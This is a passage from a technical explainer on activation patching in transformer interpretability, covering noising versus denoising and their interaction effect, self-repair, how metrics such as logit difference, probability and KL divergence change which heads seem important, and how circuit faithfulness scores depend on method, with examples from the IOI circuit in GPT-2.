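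Transformers contain pairs of heads that behave like an AND gate, where the later head depends on the earlier one's output, and pairs that behave like an OR gate, where either head can replace the other, as with the Backup Name Movers.

Patching C gives an effect of 1 in both directions, because its clean activation already contains the result of a clean A and a clean B. Denoising a late component can therefore restore the behaviour even while the earlier components it depends on stay corrupted. In the hypothetical "Nobel Peace" circuit, when both words are replaced, noising detects every part but denoising detects only the neuron.

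The same difference between denoising and noising appears when researchers patch connections instead of components. Denoising can restore "Prize" in the corrupted run with only a cross-section of the circuit, the two connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. To keep "Prize" in the clean run while noising everything else, the researcher must leave all three of the circuit's connections clean, including the one from the head to the neuron.

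### The interaction effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues express the gap between the two directions as a separate quantity. Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Let Y(s, m) be the score when the model runs on prompt s but one component has the activation it would have on prompt m. Later components recompute as usual. The two effects are

$$\text{noising} = Y(x, x) - Y(x, x')$$

$$\text{denoising} = Y(x', x) - Y(x', x')$$

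Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction effect, which uses all four runs:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(x, x) - Y(x, x') - Y(x', x) + Y(x', x')$$

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. For component A in the table, the interaction is 1 in the AND circuit, −1 in the OR circuit and 0 when C takes the average. A positive interaction means the component contributes more when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and a negative one means it contributes less.

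This equation is true by definition, so it does not show which direction measures importance better. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because denoising blocks every route by which clean information could bypass the component. They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis that some earlier work used for the denoising effect.

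However, which effect counts as pure depends on which prompt the researcher labels as corrupted. Swapping the labels turns the noising effect into the denoising effect with its sign reversed. Denoising also measures a component in a particular context, which for ABC corruption on the IOI task is a prompt that repeats no name.

A researcher who has already tested one direction can measure the interaction with just one more patched run per component, because the clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component.

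### Why the residual stream makes interaction possible

The residual stream carries information around every component. For an attention head, this bypass consists of the incoming stream and the outputs of the other heads in its layer. For an MLP layer in GPT-2, it is the stream that enters the layer. Patching a component changes its output, but the bypass keeps its values from the original prompt. Later layers receive the sum of the two and apply nonlinear operations such as softmax and normalisation, so the effect of changing either one can depend on the other.

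Suppose the stream is a single number that is 0 in the corrupted run, the clean component adds 1, the clean bypass adds 2, and later layers square the total. The clean run scores 3² = 9. Corrupting the component leaves 2² = 4, so the noising effect is 5. Restoring the component in the corrupted run gives 1² = 1, so the denoising effect is 1. The component's output changes by the same amount in both experiments, but the effects differ by 4, which is the interaction between the component and the bypass.

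If the later layers had doubled the total instead, both effects would have been 2 and the interaction would have been 0. What matters is the curvature of the later computation, meaning how much its slope changes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the bound

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B is the same difference for the bypass. The function Ψ maps the residual stream to the score, and its second derivatives measure the curvature. The maximum is over the parallelogram whose corners are the values of the stream in the four runs. In the example, the second derivative of squaring is 2, so the bound is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, which equals the interaction. The same curvature causes errors in gradient-based estimates of patching effects.

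The interaction is zero if the corruption leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged, or if the effects of changing each are additive.

### How far the two directions disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head once by its noising effect and once by its denoising effect, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. It was 0.603 for a gender bias task, 0.513 for comparing years and 0.509 for IOI with ABC corruption. The rankings agreed even less in larger models, with correlations of 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for comparing years in GPT-2 XL.

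They attribute the pattern to the similarity of the two prompts, since similar prompts should produce small changes in both the component and its bypass. But the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to this similarity. The years task changes only the last two digits of one year in the corrupted prompt, yet its correlation is far lower than that of subject–verb agreement. To find out whether direction matters for a particular pair of prompts, a researcher has to measure the effect in both directions.

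Interactions are rare in the compiled models that researchers use to test circuit discovery methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of the 129 Tracr programs they studied from InterpBench, a benchmark of such models, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every prompt pair. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

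Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer models, stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when a single operation combines the patched component's output with something else the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Noising and denoising therefore give the same answer in most compiled programs. A method can recover every true edge in such a program and still miss components in a trained model, because the program doesn't test whether the method can handle components whose effects depend on the rest of the model.

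### Which heads each direction under-ranks

The IOI circuit shows which components are at risk. The table gives the effects on the logit difference that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured for selected heads using ABC corruption. It also gives each head's rank among all 144, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
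|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
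| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising ranks the heads that write the answer too low. Head 9.9 has by far the largest denoising effect, but under noising an interaction of nearly equal size and opposite sign cancels most of it. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head under denoising but the third most harmful under noising. The four Backup Name Movers that behave most like Name Movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising but between 15 and 128 under noising.

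Denoising ranks the heads that supply information to other heads too low. All nine Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads are in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 is under denoising. Restoring one of these heads in an ABC run does little because the heads that use its signal are still processing a prompt without a repeated name. Head 8.6 ranks first under noising and 133rd under denoising for a similar reason. A circuit made of the top 26 heads from either ranking would therefore miss part of the mechanism.

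These figures are averages, and the effects vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the published circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than its average.

The sign of the interaction is only a rough guide to a head's role. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative interactions and resemble the Name Movers, which suggests that they could replace the Name Movers. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all three Name Movers barely changed the effect of these heads. The effects of other backups did change. The noising effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2, which had hurt the task and now helped, rose from −0.36 to 0.24.

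### Self-repair

Noising can also understate a component's role because of self-repair, in which later components make up for some of the loss from an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts by comparing two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the model's top answer when all later layers keep their original outputs. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the researcher resample-ablates the layer and lets later layers respond.

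"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that answer was ablated. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

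The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs whose opposing effect weakened, so no other component had replaced the ablated layer's function. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned backup behaviour from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The model in this study was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

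Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the part of the change in the correct token's logit that the ablated head's own change does not explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. Self-repair was incomplete on average but varied widely, and on some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

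Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is below S and all remaining contributions increase. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except this step, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

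Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. The effect depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They present this as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. They also describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

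Single neurons also contribute to self-repair by counteracting a head's effect less once the head is ablated. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

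Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery usually works despite incomplete self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and can still be detected when their measured effect is reduced. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be missed, because the amount of self-repair varies between components.

### Backups or counterweights

Researchers still disagree about whether self-repair is a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already opposing the ablated one and stop when it is removed. They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half the signal for the verdict, then varied that signal using a dose λ. A dose of 1 is the clean activation, −1 is the activation from a matched statement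 with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between.

For 68 of 81 later neurons and other small units, the contribution to the verdict changed reliably with the dose, following a nearly straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes less to the verdict as the signal grows stronger. Of the 68 units, 52 were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict score by 2.1 in the clean run but raised it by 3.9 when the researchers moved the signal far enough in the opposite direction. A backup would stay inactive until the signal was lost and then switch on, so its contribution would not follow a straight line. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could test also fitted a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

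On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation perturb activations by different amounts, so each can produce a different amount of apparent self-repair in the same circuit. The researchers do not control the size of these perturbations, which depends on the prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling, far below the earlier 30%. They measured a difference between logits, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit. This may explain part of the gap, because rescaling adds less to a small difference than to a large logit. The 81 units are also a selected group, chosen because their output promotes or suppresses words for "true" and "false".

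*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in the text. After the removals, backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the copied token almost stopped doing so.

Components also often oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output, so ablating a layer should also remove some of the correction that follows it. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, and because most detailed measurements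 of interaction come from GPT-2, they may not represent how layers interact in these newer models.

### Patching several components at once

Effects measured one component at a time need not add up when a researcher patches several together. For two components, Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the joint noising effect as

$$N(A, B) = N(A) + N(B) + X(A, B)$$

The cross-interaction X(A, B) is the change in either component's noising effect when the other is already corrupted. In the OR circuit, the noising effect is 0 for A or B alone and 1 for both together, so X is 1. In the AND circuit, the effect is 1 for either alone and still 1 for both, so X is −1. These signs are the reverse of the gates' individual interactions because X measures the interaction between two patched components, while an individual interaction is between one component and the rest of the model. With more than two components,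 each group of three or more can add a further interaction term.

Interactions between components in GPT-2 small can be negative or positive. All 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition head with a Previous Token, Duplicate Token or Induction head have a negative cross-interaction, as expected when one head depends on another. On the years task, mean-ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, which ablating one layer at a time would not reveal.

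*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of change to search for backups. On the IOI task, its method first removes the three Name Movers, then ranks every other head by how much its own ablation effect grows as a result. Removing the Name Movers alone changed the logit difference by just 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the eight Backup Name Movers as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

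When Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers, their method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing. However, Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the Name Movers, so some agreement between the two methods is expected. The method also requires the researcher to know beforehand which components to remove.

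Interactions between large groups of components can make a part of the model appear more important than the whole. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in the clean run with their values on ABC prompts. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing the 26 heads lowered it more than replacing all 144 on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

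The other 118 heads account for the difference. When the circuit is intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model. When the circuit is already ablated, ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. This complicates faithfulness tests, which ablate everything outside a circuit, because the effect of the outside heads depends on whether the circuit is intact.

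Denoising several components together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda compared sliding-window patching, which Meng and colleagues used to restore neighbouring MLP layers jointly, with restoring each layer separately and summing the effects. In GPT-2 XL, with Gaussian noise as the corruption and the probability of the correct answer as the metric, the peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak joint effect was also typically at least 20% higher with other corruption methods and metrics.

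Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers can produce a stronger peak than restoring one layer at a time. Restoring the whole window prevents corrupted information from passing between the layers inside it, which restoring one layer cannot do. The layers may also carry out a step together that none of them can complete alone, as in an AND gate. In either case, the peak measures the window's combined effect and does not show that its central layer is especially important. When they restored one layer at a time, they found only a weak peak, at layer 15.

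## Logit difference, probability and other metrics

After each patched run, the researcher has to reduce the model's logits to a single score. The choice of score can change which components seem important and whether they seem to help or hurt, even when the prompts and patches stay the same.

### The common metrics

Let z_k be the logit of token k, r the correct answer and r′ a chosen wrong answer. In the IOI example, r is "Mary" and r′ is "John". The main continuous metrics are

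$$\text{logit difference} = z_r - z_{r'}$$

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

$$\log P(r) = z_r - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k P_{\text{clean}}(k)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(k)}{P(k)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the output matches the clean run's, so the denoising effect is the amount by which a patch lowers it. Rank and accuracy are discrete metrics. The rank of the correct answer is the number of tokens with a higher logit, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which this rank is 0.

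An invented model with a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", shows what some of these metrics miss. In the corrupted run the logits are 0, 2 and 2, which gives "Mary" a probability of 6.3%. The table shows how four patches would change each score.

| Patch | Logit of "Mary" | Logit difference | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "Mary" by 2 | +2 | +2 | +1.66 | +27.0 points |
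| Raises both names by 2 | +2 | 0 | +0.52 | +4.3 points |
| Lowers "John" by 2 | 0 | +2 | +0.52 | +4.3 points |
| Raises all three tokens by 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Probability and log probability give the same result for a patch that favours names in general and a patch that weakens only "John". Logit difference distinguishes these patches, but it does not show whether a patch promoted "Mary" or suppressed "John". The raw logit rises even in the last row, where the model's output has not changed.

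Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference for IOI because it cancels out the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head helps the model predict that a name comes next, but doesn't help it choose between the two names. Studying how the model recognises that a name comes next would therefore require a different metric.

### Why probability exaggerates some layers

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so they tend to shift logits by a certain amount. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider logits a more natural unit than probabilities, though they note exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the current logit difference.

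The effect of a shift on the probability depends on the starting point. The log-odds of an answer with probability P are log(P / (1 − P)), and adding 2 to the answer's logit always adds 2 to its log-odds. The same shift can have very different effects on the other two scores:

| Log-odds before and after | Probability before and after | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
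| −4 to −2 | 1.8% to 11.9% | +10.1 points | +1.89 |
| −1 to 1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | +46.2 points | +1.00 |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | +1.6 points | +0.02 |

Measuring probability can make a gradual process look sudden. Suppose a researcher restores the residual stream at successive layers, and each layer raises the log-odds by 2, from −8 to 6 over seven steps. The two steps between −2 and 2 account for 76 percentage points of the rise in probability, so on a plot of probability, those two layers would seem to determine the answer.

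Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, logit difference rises modestly while probability jumps. Probability and log probability then level off because the correct answer is already the model's top guess and neither can rise much further. The rank of the answer jumps around layer 15, when the answer passes the last tokens ranked above it, but doesn't reflect the other changes.

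Accuracy has the same problem as rank. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and restoring any one of three components adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference starts at −5, restoring any one component leaves the answer wrong, so all three score zero on accuracy. If it starts at −1, restoring any one corrects the answer, so all three get the full score. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploration but consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

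Dividing by a probability can exaggerate a peak even more. In their arithmetic experiments on GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda also tried a metric from Stolfo and colleagues whose larger term is

$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(r) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)}{P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)}$$

Under token replacement, this metric gave an extremely sharp peak. The corrupted run usually gives the correct answer a tiny probability, and dividing by it magnifies the differences between layers. For example, a rise of one percentage point scores 10 if the corrupted probability is 0.001, but only 0.1 if it is 0.1. The peak was much weaker under noise, which left the correct answer with a larger probability.

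### Negative components that probability misses

Probability can also hide components that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, because it cannot fall below zero. Restoring a Negative Name Mover's clean output in the corrupted run should lower the score for the correct name. If the corruption has already reduced that name's probability to almost zero, the probability can barely fall further.

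This explains why Zhang and Nanda detected head 11.10 with logit difference but not with probability when they replaced S2. The correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Across all heads, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which put the cut-off for a negative head, two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027. A head had to remove nearly all the remaining probability to reach that cut-off. Head 10.7 did, but head 11.10 scored −0.022.

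That score understates what the head does. On a single prompt, a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 lowers the log-odds by about 1.3. The same change in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.5 by 0.29. Under noise, the corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of 0.13, which was high enough for the probability metric to detect both negative heads.

With ABC corruption, the average probability of the original name was only 0.0005, so it had little room to fall. Patching detected neither Negative Name Mover when measured by probability, but could still detect them when measured by logit difference. Log probability avoids this problem because it has no lower limit. A fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.003 lowers log probability by 2.3.

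Noising should also leave the probability more room to change. Corrupting a negative head in the clean run raises the correct name's probability, which starts at only 0.48. But on a task where the clean model is almost certain of the correct answer, the probability could hardly rise. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising.

KL divergence is not a dependable substitute. It detected both negative heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, but neither when they corrupted S1 and IO.

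In one experiment, a head's effect changed sign with the metric. On a year-comparison task, restoring head 6.1 under noise lowered the logit difference score but raised the probability score. The probability score sums the probabilities of all years later than the one in the prompt. The logit difference score sums the logits of those later years and subtracts the logits of the earlier years.

These sums do not always have the same number of terms. If the prompt gives the year 1745, there are 54 later two-digit endings and 45 earlier ones. A component that adds 1 to the logit of every two-digit number would raise the score by 9 without favouring later years. Subtracting averages instead of sums would avoid this. Zhang and Nanda do not explain the reversal for head 6.1, so it is unclear whether the unequal number of terms caused it.

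### How the metric moves factual recall

Meng and colleagues used probability as their metric when they concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at the last subject token. To test how far this conclusion depends on the metric, Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP layers at every token position. They summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

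| Corruption method | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under token replacement, the last subject token has over four times the effect of the middle tokens by probability, but only slightly more by logit difference. Under noise, the middle tokens have the larger total effect by logit difference, but the smaller one by probability. Probability also gives more weight to the last subject token than logit difference does with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

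The shape of the probability curve could account for some of this. Suppose restoring one position raises the log-odds from −4 to 0 and restoring another raises them from −4 to −2. The first effect is twice as large in log-odds but almost five times as large in probability (48 points against 10). Probability can therefore exaggerate the gap between the largest effect and the others. Logit difference gives much weaker evidence that recall is concentrated at the last subject token, though it doesn't rule out an important role for that token.

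### When damage looks like recovery

Logit difference can also mislead, because it improves whenever the wrong answer loses ground. Suppose the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run. A patch then damages the model so badly that it no longer favours either city. The logit difference is now 0, and the patching effect is

$$\frac{0 - (-5)}{5 - (-5)} = 0.5$$

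The patch seems to restore half the behaviour, but the model may be no more likely to answer "Paris". If "Rome" had a probability of 80% in the corrupted run, "Paris" had about 0.5%. After the patch, each could have 0.5% or less, with the remaining probability spread over unrelated words.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider this error a particular concern because a corrupted prompt usually makes the model confident of the wrong answer. Almost any patch that flattens the output will therefore raise the logit difference. They advise checking the logits or log probabilities of the two answers separately. The risk should be smaller with noise if the noisy run has no strong preference for "Rome", because the patch then has little preference to remove.

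*Test, then Route* (2026) studies how language models follow conditional rules given in the prompt, where the answer is one of two labels. It counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the two labels together still have a probability of at least 0.30. The damaged model in the example would fail this test, because "Paris" and "Rome" together have a probability of about 1% at most. The study also reports a normalised logit difference, whose formula doesn't include this condition, so the labels' combined probability has to be checked separately.

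### Choosing the wrong answer

A logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher subtracts. With a matched corrupted prompt, the natural choice is that prompt's own answer, such as "Rome" for a prompt about the Colosseum. Gaussian noise provides no second answer, so Zhang and Nanda reused the one from token replacement to make the methods comparable. The metric stays the same if a component changes only the logit of a third answer, such as "London".

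When a task has many possible answers, researchers can compare the correct one with an average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that choose one of ten expressions of confidence, such as "Highly likely". Its metric is

$$z_{y^*} - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \ne y^*} z_k$$

Here y* is the expression the model chose in the clean run. Averaging over the competitors avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but it can understate an important change. If a patch lowers the strongest competitor's logit by 3 and leaves the other eight unchanged, the difference from that competitor rises by 3, but the difference from the average rises by only 0.33. The study also reports how often the most likely first token changes, which would reflect this patch only if it changed the model's top choice.

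*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options. The stated reason is that some components support the correct answer by lowering the logits of the others, which a "simple logit difference" would overlook. A metric that tracks only the correct answer's logit would overlook this effect, but the difference between the correct answer's logit and a wrong answer's would capture it, provided the researcher chose a wrong answer whose logit the component lowers.

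### What KL divergence adds

KL divergence does not require choosing a wrong answer, so it is useful when a behaviour affects many tokens. However, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it also picks up variation that may not matter to the researcher.

Suppose the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, "John" 0.01, "the" 0.30 and "her" 0.19. The table compares two patches that move the output about equally far from this distribution.

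| Patched output | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "the" and "her" exchange probabilities | 0.050 | 3.91 (unchanged) |
| 0.065 of probability moves from "Mary" to "John" | 0.049 | 1.76 |

The two patches do equal damage as measured by KL divergence, but the first doesn't reduce the logit difference, while the second removes more than half of the logit preference for "Mary". KL divergence also doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. In noising, a patch that makes the model more accurate than the clean run increases the divergence, just as a harmful patch does.

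The metrics sometimes agree closely. *Weight Patching* (2026) scored components of Llama-3.1-8B on the "English Capital" task, once by KL divergence and once by how similar an internal vector was to a reference vector. The same areas of the model stood out under both scores, and the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons overlapped heavily. This is reassuring for that task, but the comparison did not include logit difference, and neither score isolates the choice between two particular answers.

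*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a much larger disagreement. The study grouped attention heads that tend to be active together, then ablated each group to test whether it was a circuit. In Pythia 1B, on natural text, ablating one group affected the target token's logit 25 times as much as the loss (how poorly the model predicts the text), measured in standard deviations. The target logit collapsed, while the loss was partly protected.

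The study attributes this to later layers reconstructing some of the missing output. It may also be partly because many logits fell together, which would lower the target logit without lowering its probability by as much. The study proposes reporting loss, accuracy and target logit together, but presents this as an observation that needs testing on many more models.

### Answers that span several tokens

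All these metrics score a single next token, but many answers are longer. A common shortcut is to score only the first token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for country names that span several tokens. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to study citation, measuring the logit difference between an opening square bracket and a full stop. This captures whether the model starts a citation, but not whether it cites the right source. The study also uses a single template and keeps only examples where the clean and corrupted runs clearly prefer opposite tokens.

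First tokens are of no use when both answers begin the same way. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, 120 and 125 have the same first two tokens, so a logit difference at the first token is 0 in every run. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read values from bar charts, therefore scores the complete answer:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{input},\, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

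In teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the answer's earlier tokens and records the probability the model gives to the next one. The score of the original chart's answer minus the score of the altered chart's answer then replaces the logit difference in the usual scaled patching effect. If the answers are 120 and 125, the shared digits cancel out, so only the last digit affects the result.

### Free-form responses

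The same calculation works for whole responses. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) subtracts the log probability of a response that people rejected from that of the one they preferred. It then swaps the activations of one layer at a time between a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, and measures how this difference changes.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extend the approach to behaviours with no identifiable answer token, such as writing in verse. They first collect the model's responses to "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?". They then run the model on the prose prompt, give one attention head the activation it has on the verse prompt, and calculate

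$$\log P(\text{verse response}) - \log P(\text{prose response})$$

The formula does not subtract the unpatched run's score, but that score is the same for every head, so subtracting it would not change the ranking. The alternative is to let the patched model write freely and have people or another model judge the result. In a workshop paper on the same approach, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues object that such judgements are costly and give only coarse feedback.

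Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested their rankings by steering, or changing the activations of the top-ranked heads to produce the desired behaviour. The three tasks were refusing requests, criticising work instead of flattering its author, and writing in verse. On three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering succeeded 40% of the time on average with heads chosen by patching, 34% with heads chosen by linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and 27% with random heads. To count as a success, a response needed top marks from a judge model for the behaviour, relevance and fluency.

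The metric did not make up for a poor choice of replacement. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and kept the same metric, the chosen heads did no better than random ones, at 26%. Results also varied by task. For verse in the Qwen model, one steering method succeeded 45% of the time with heads chosen by probes and 20% with heads chosen by patching. The experiments do not show that scoring the full response works better than scoring its first token, because the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

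A total over a whole response has problems that a single logit difference does not. A patch could make the model more likely to write verse in general without making it more likely to write the poem in the dataset. Teacher forcing may also hide later effects, because a model that has already received several lines of verse will probably continue in verse whatever the patch does.

Damage to the model can also favour the shorter response. If a patch made the model guess uniformly among 50,000 tokens, each token would add −10.8 to a response's total log probability, so a poem ten tokens shorter than the prose would score 108 higher. Matching the lengths of the two responses would remove this advantage, though damage could still narrow the gap between their scores.

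Some tasks have no natural pair of contrasting responses. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes "clean-to-clean" patching for open-ended text with no labelled answer. The method uses the model's own sampled response instead of a label, and adds padding tokens to the prompt so that the two have the same length.

Long reasoning before a short answer poses a different problem because there are many tokens to patch from. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) took head outputs from each token of a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run without reasoning, at the position just after "The answer is". Results for individual tokens were noisy, so the study averaged them by part of speech, such as noun or verb. These averages are easier to read but can hide one decisive noun among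 many that have no effect.

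## How faithfulness scores for whole circuits depend on method

To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually run the model on clean prompts, ablate everything outside the circuit, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For the IOI task, the score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

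M is the full model's logits, and F is the logits of the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their 26-head circuit. The full model's logit for the right name is higher than its logit for the wrong name by 3.56 on average, so the difference for the circuit alone would be about 3.1.

Researchers can run three other tests by changing the direction of the intervention, the set of components or both. In one, they restore the circuit's clean activations on a corrupted prompt and check whether the behaviour returns. This also tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but more leniently than the usual test. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored activations can also reach later components outside the circuit, which may then help to produce the answer. Ablating all the edges outside the circuit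 blocks those routes.

### The IOI circuit's score of 87%

Miller and colleagues repeated the IOI test and varied its details. The table compares the original choices with the alternatives they tried.

| Original choice | Alternative | Effect of the alternative on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate heads (nodes) | Ablate edges | Substantially higher |
| Mean ablation | Resample ablation from ABC prompts | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
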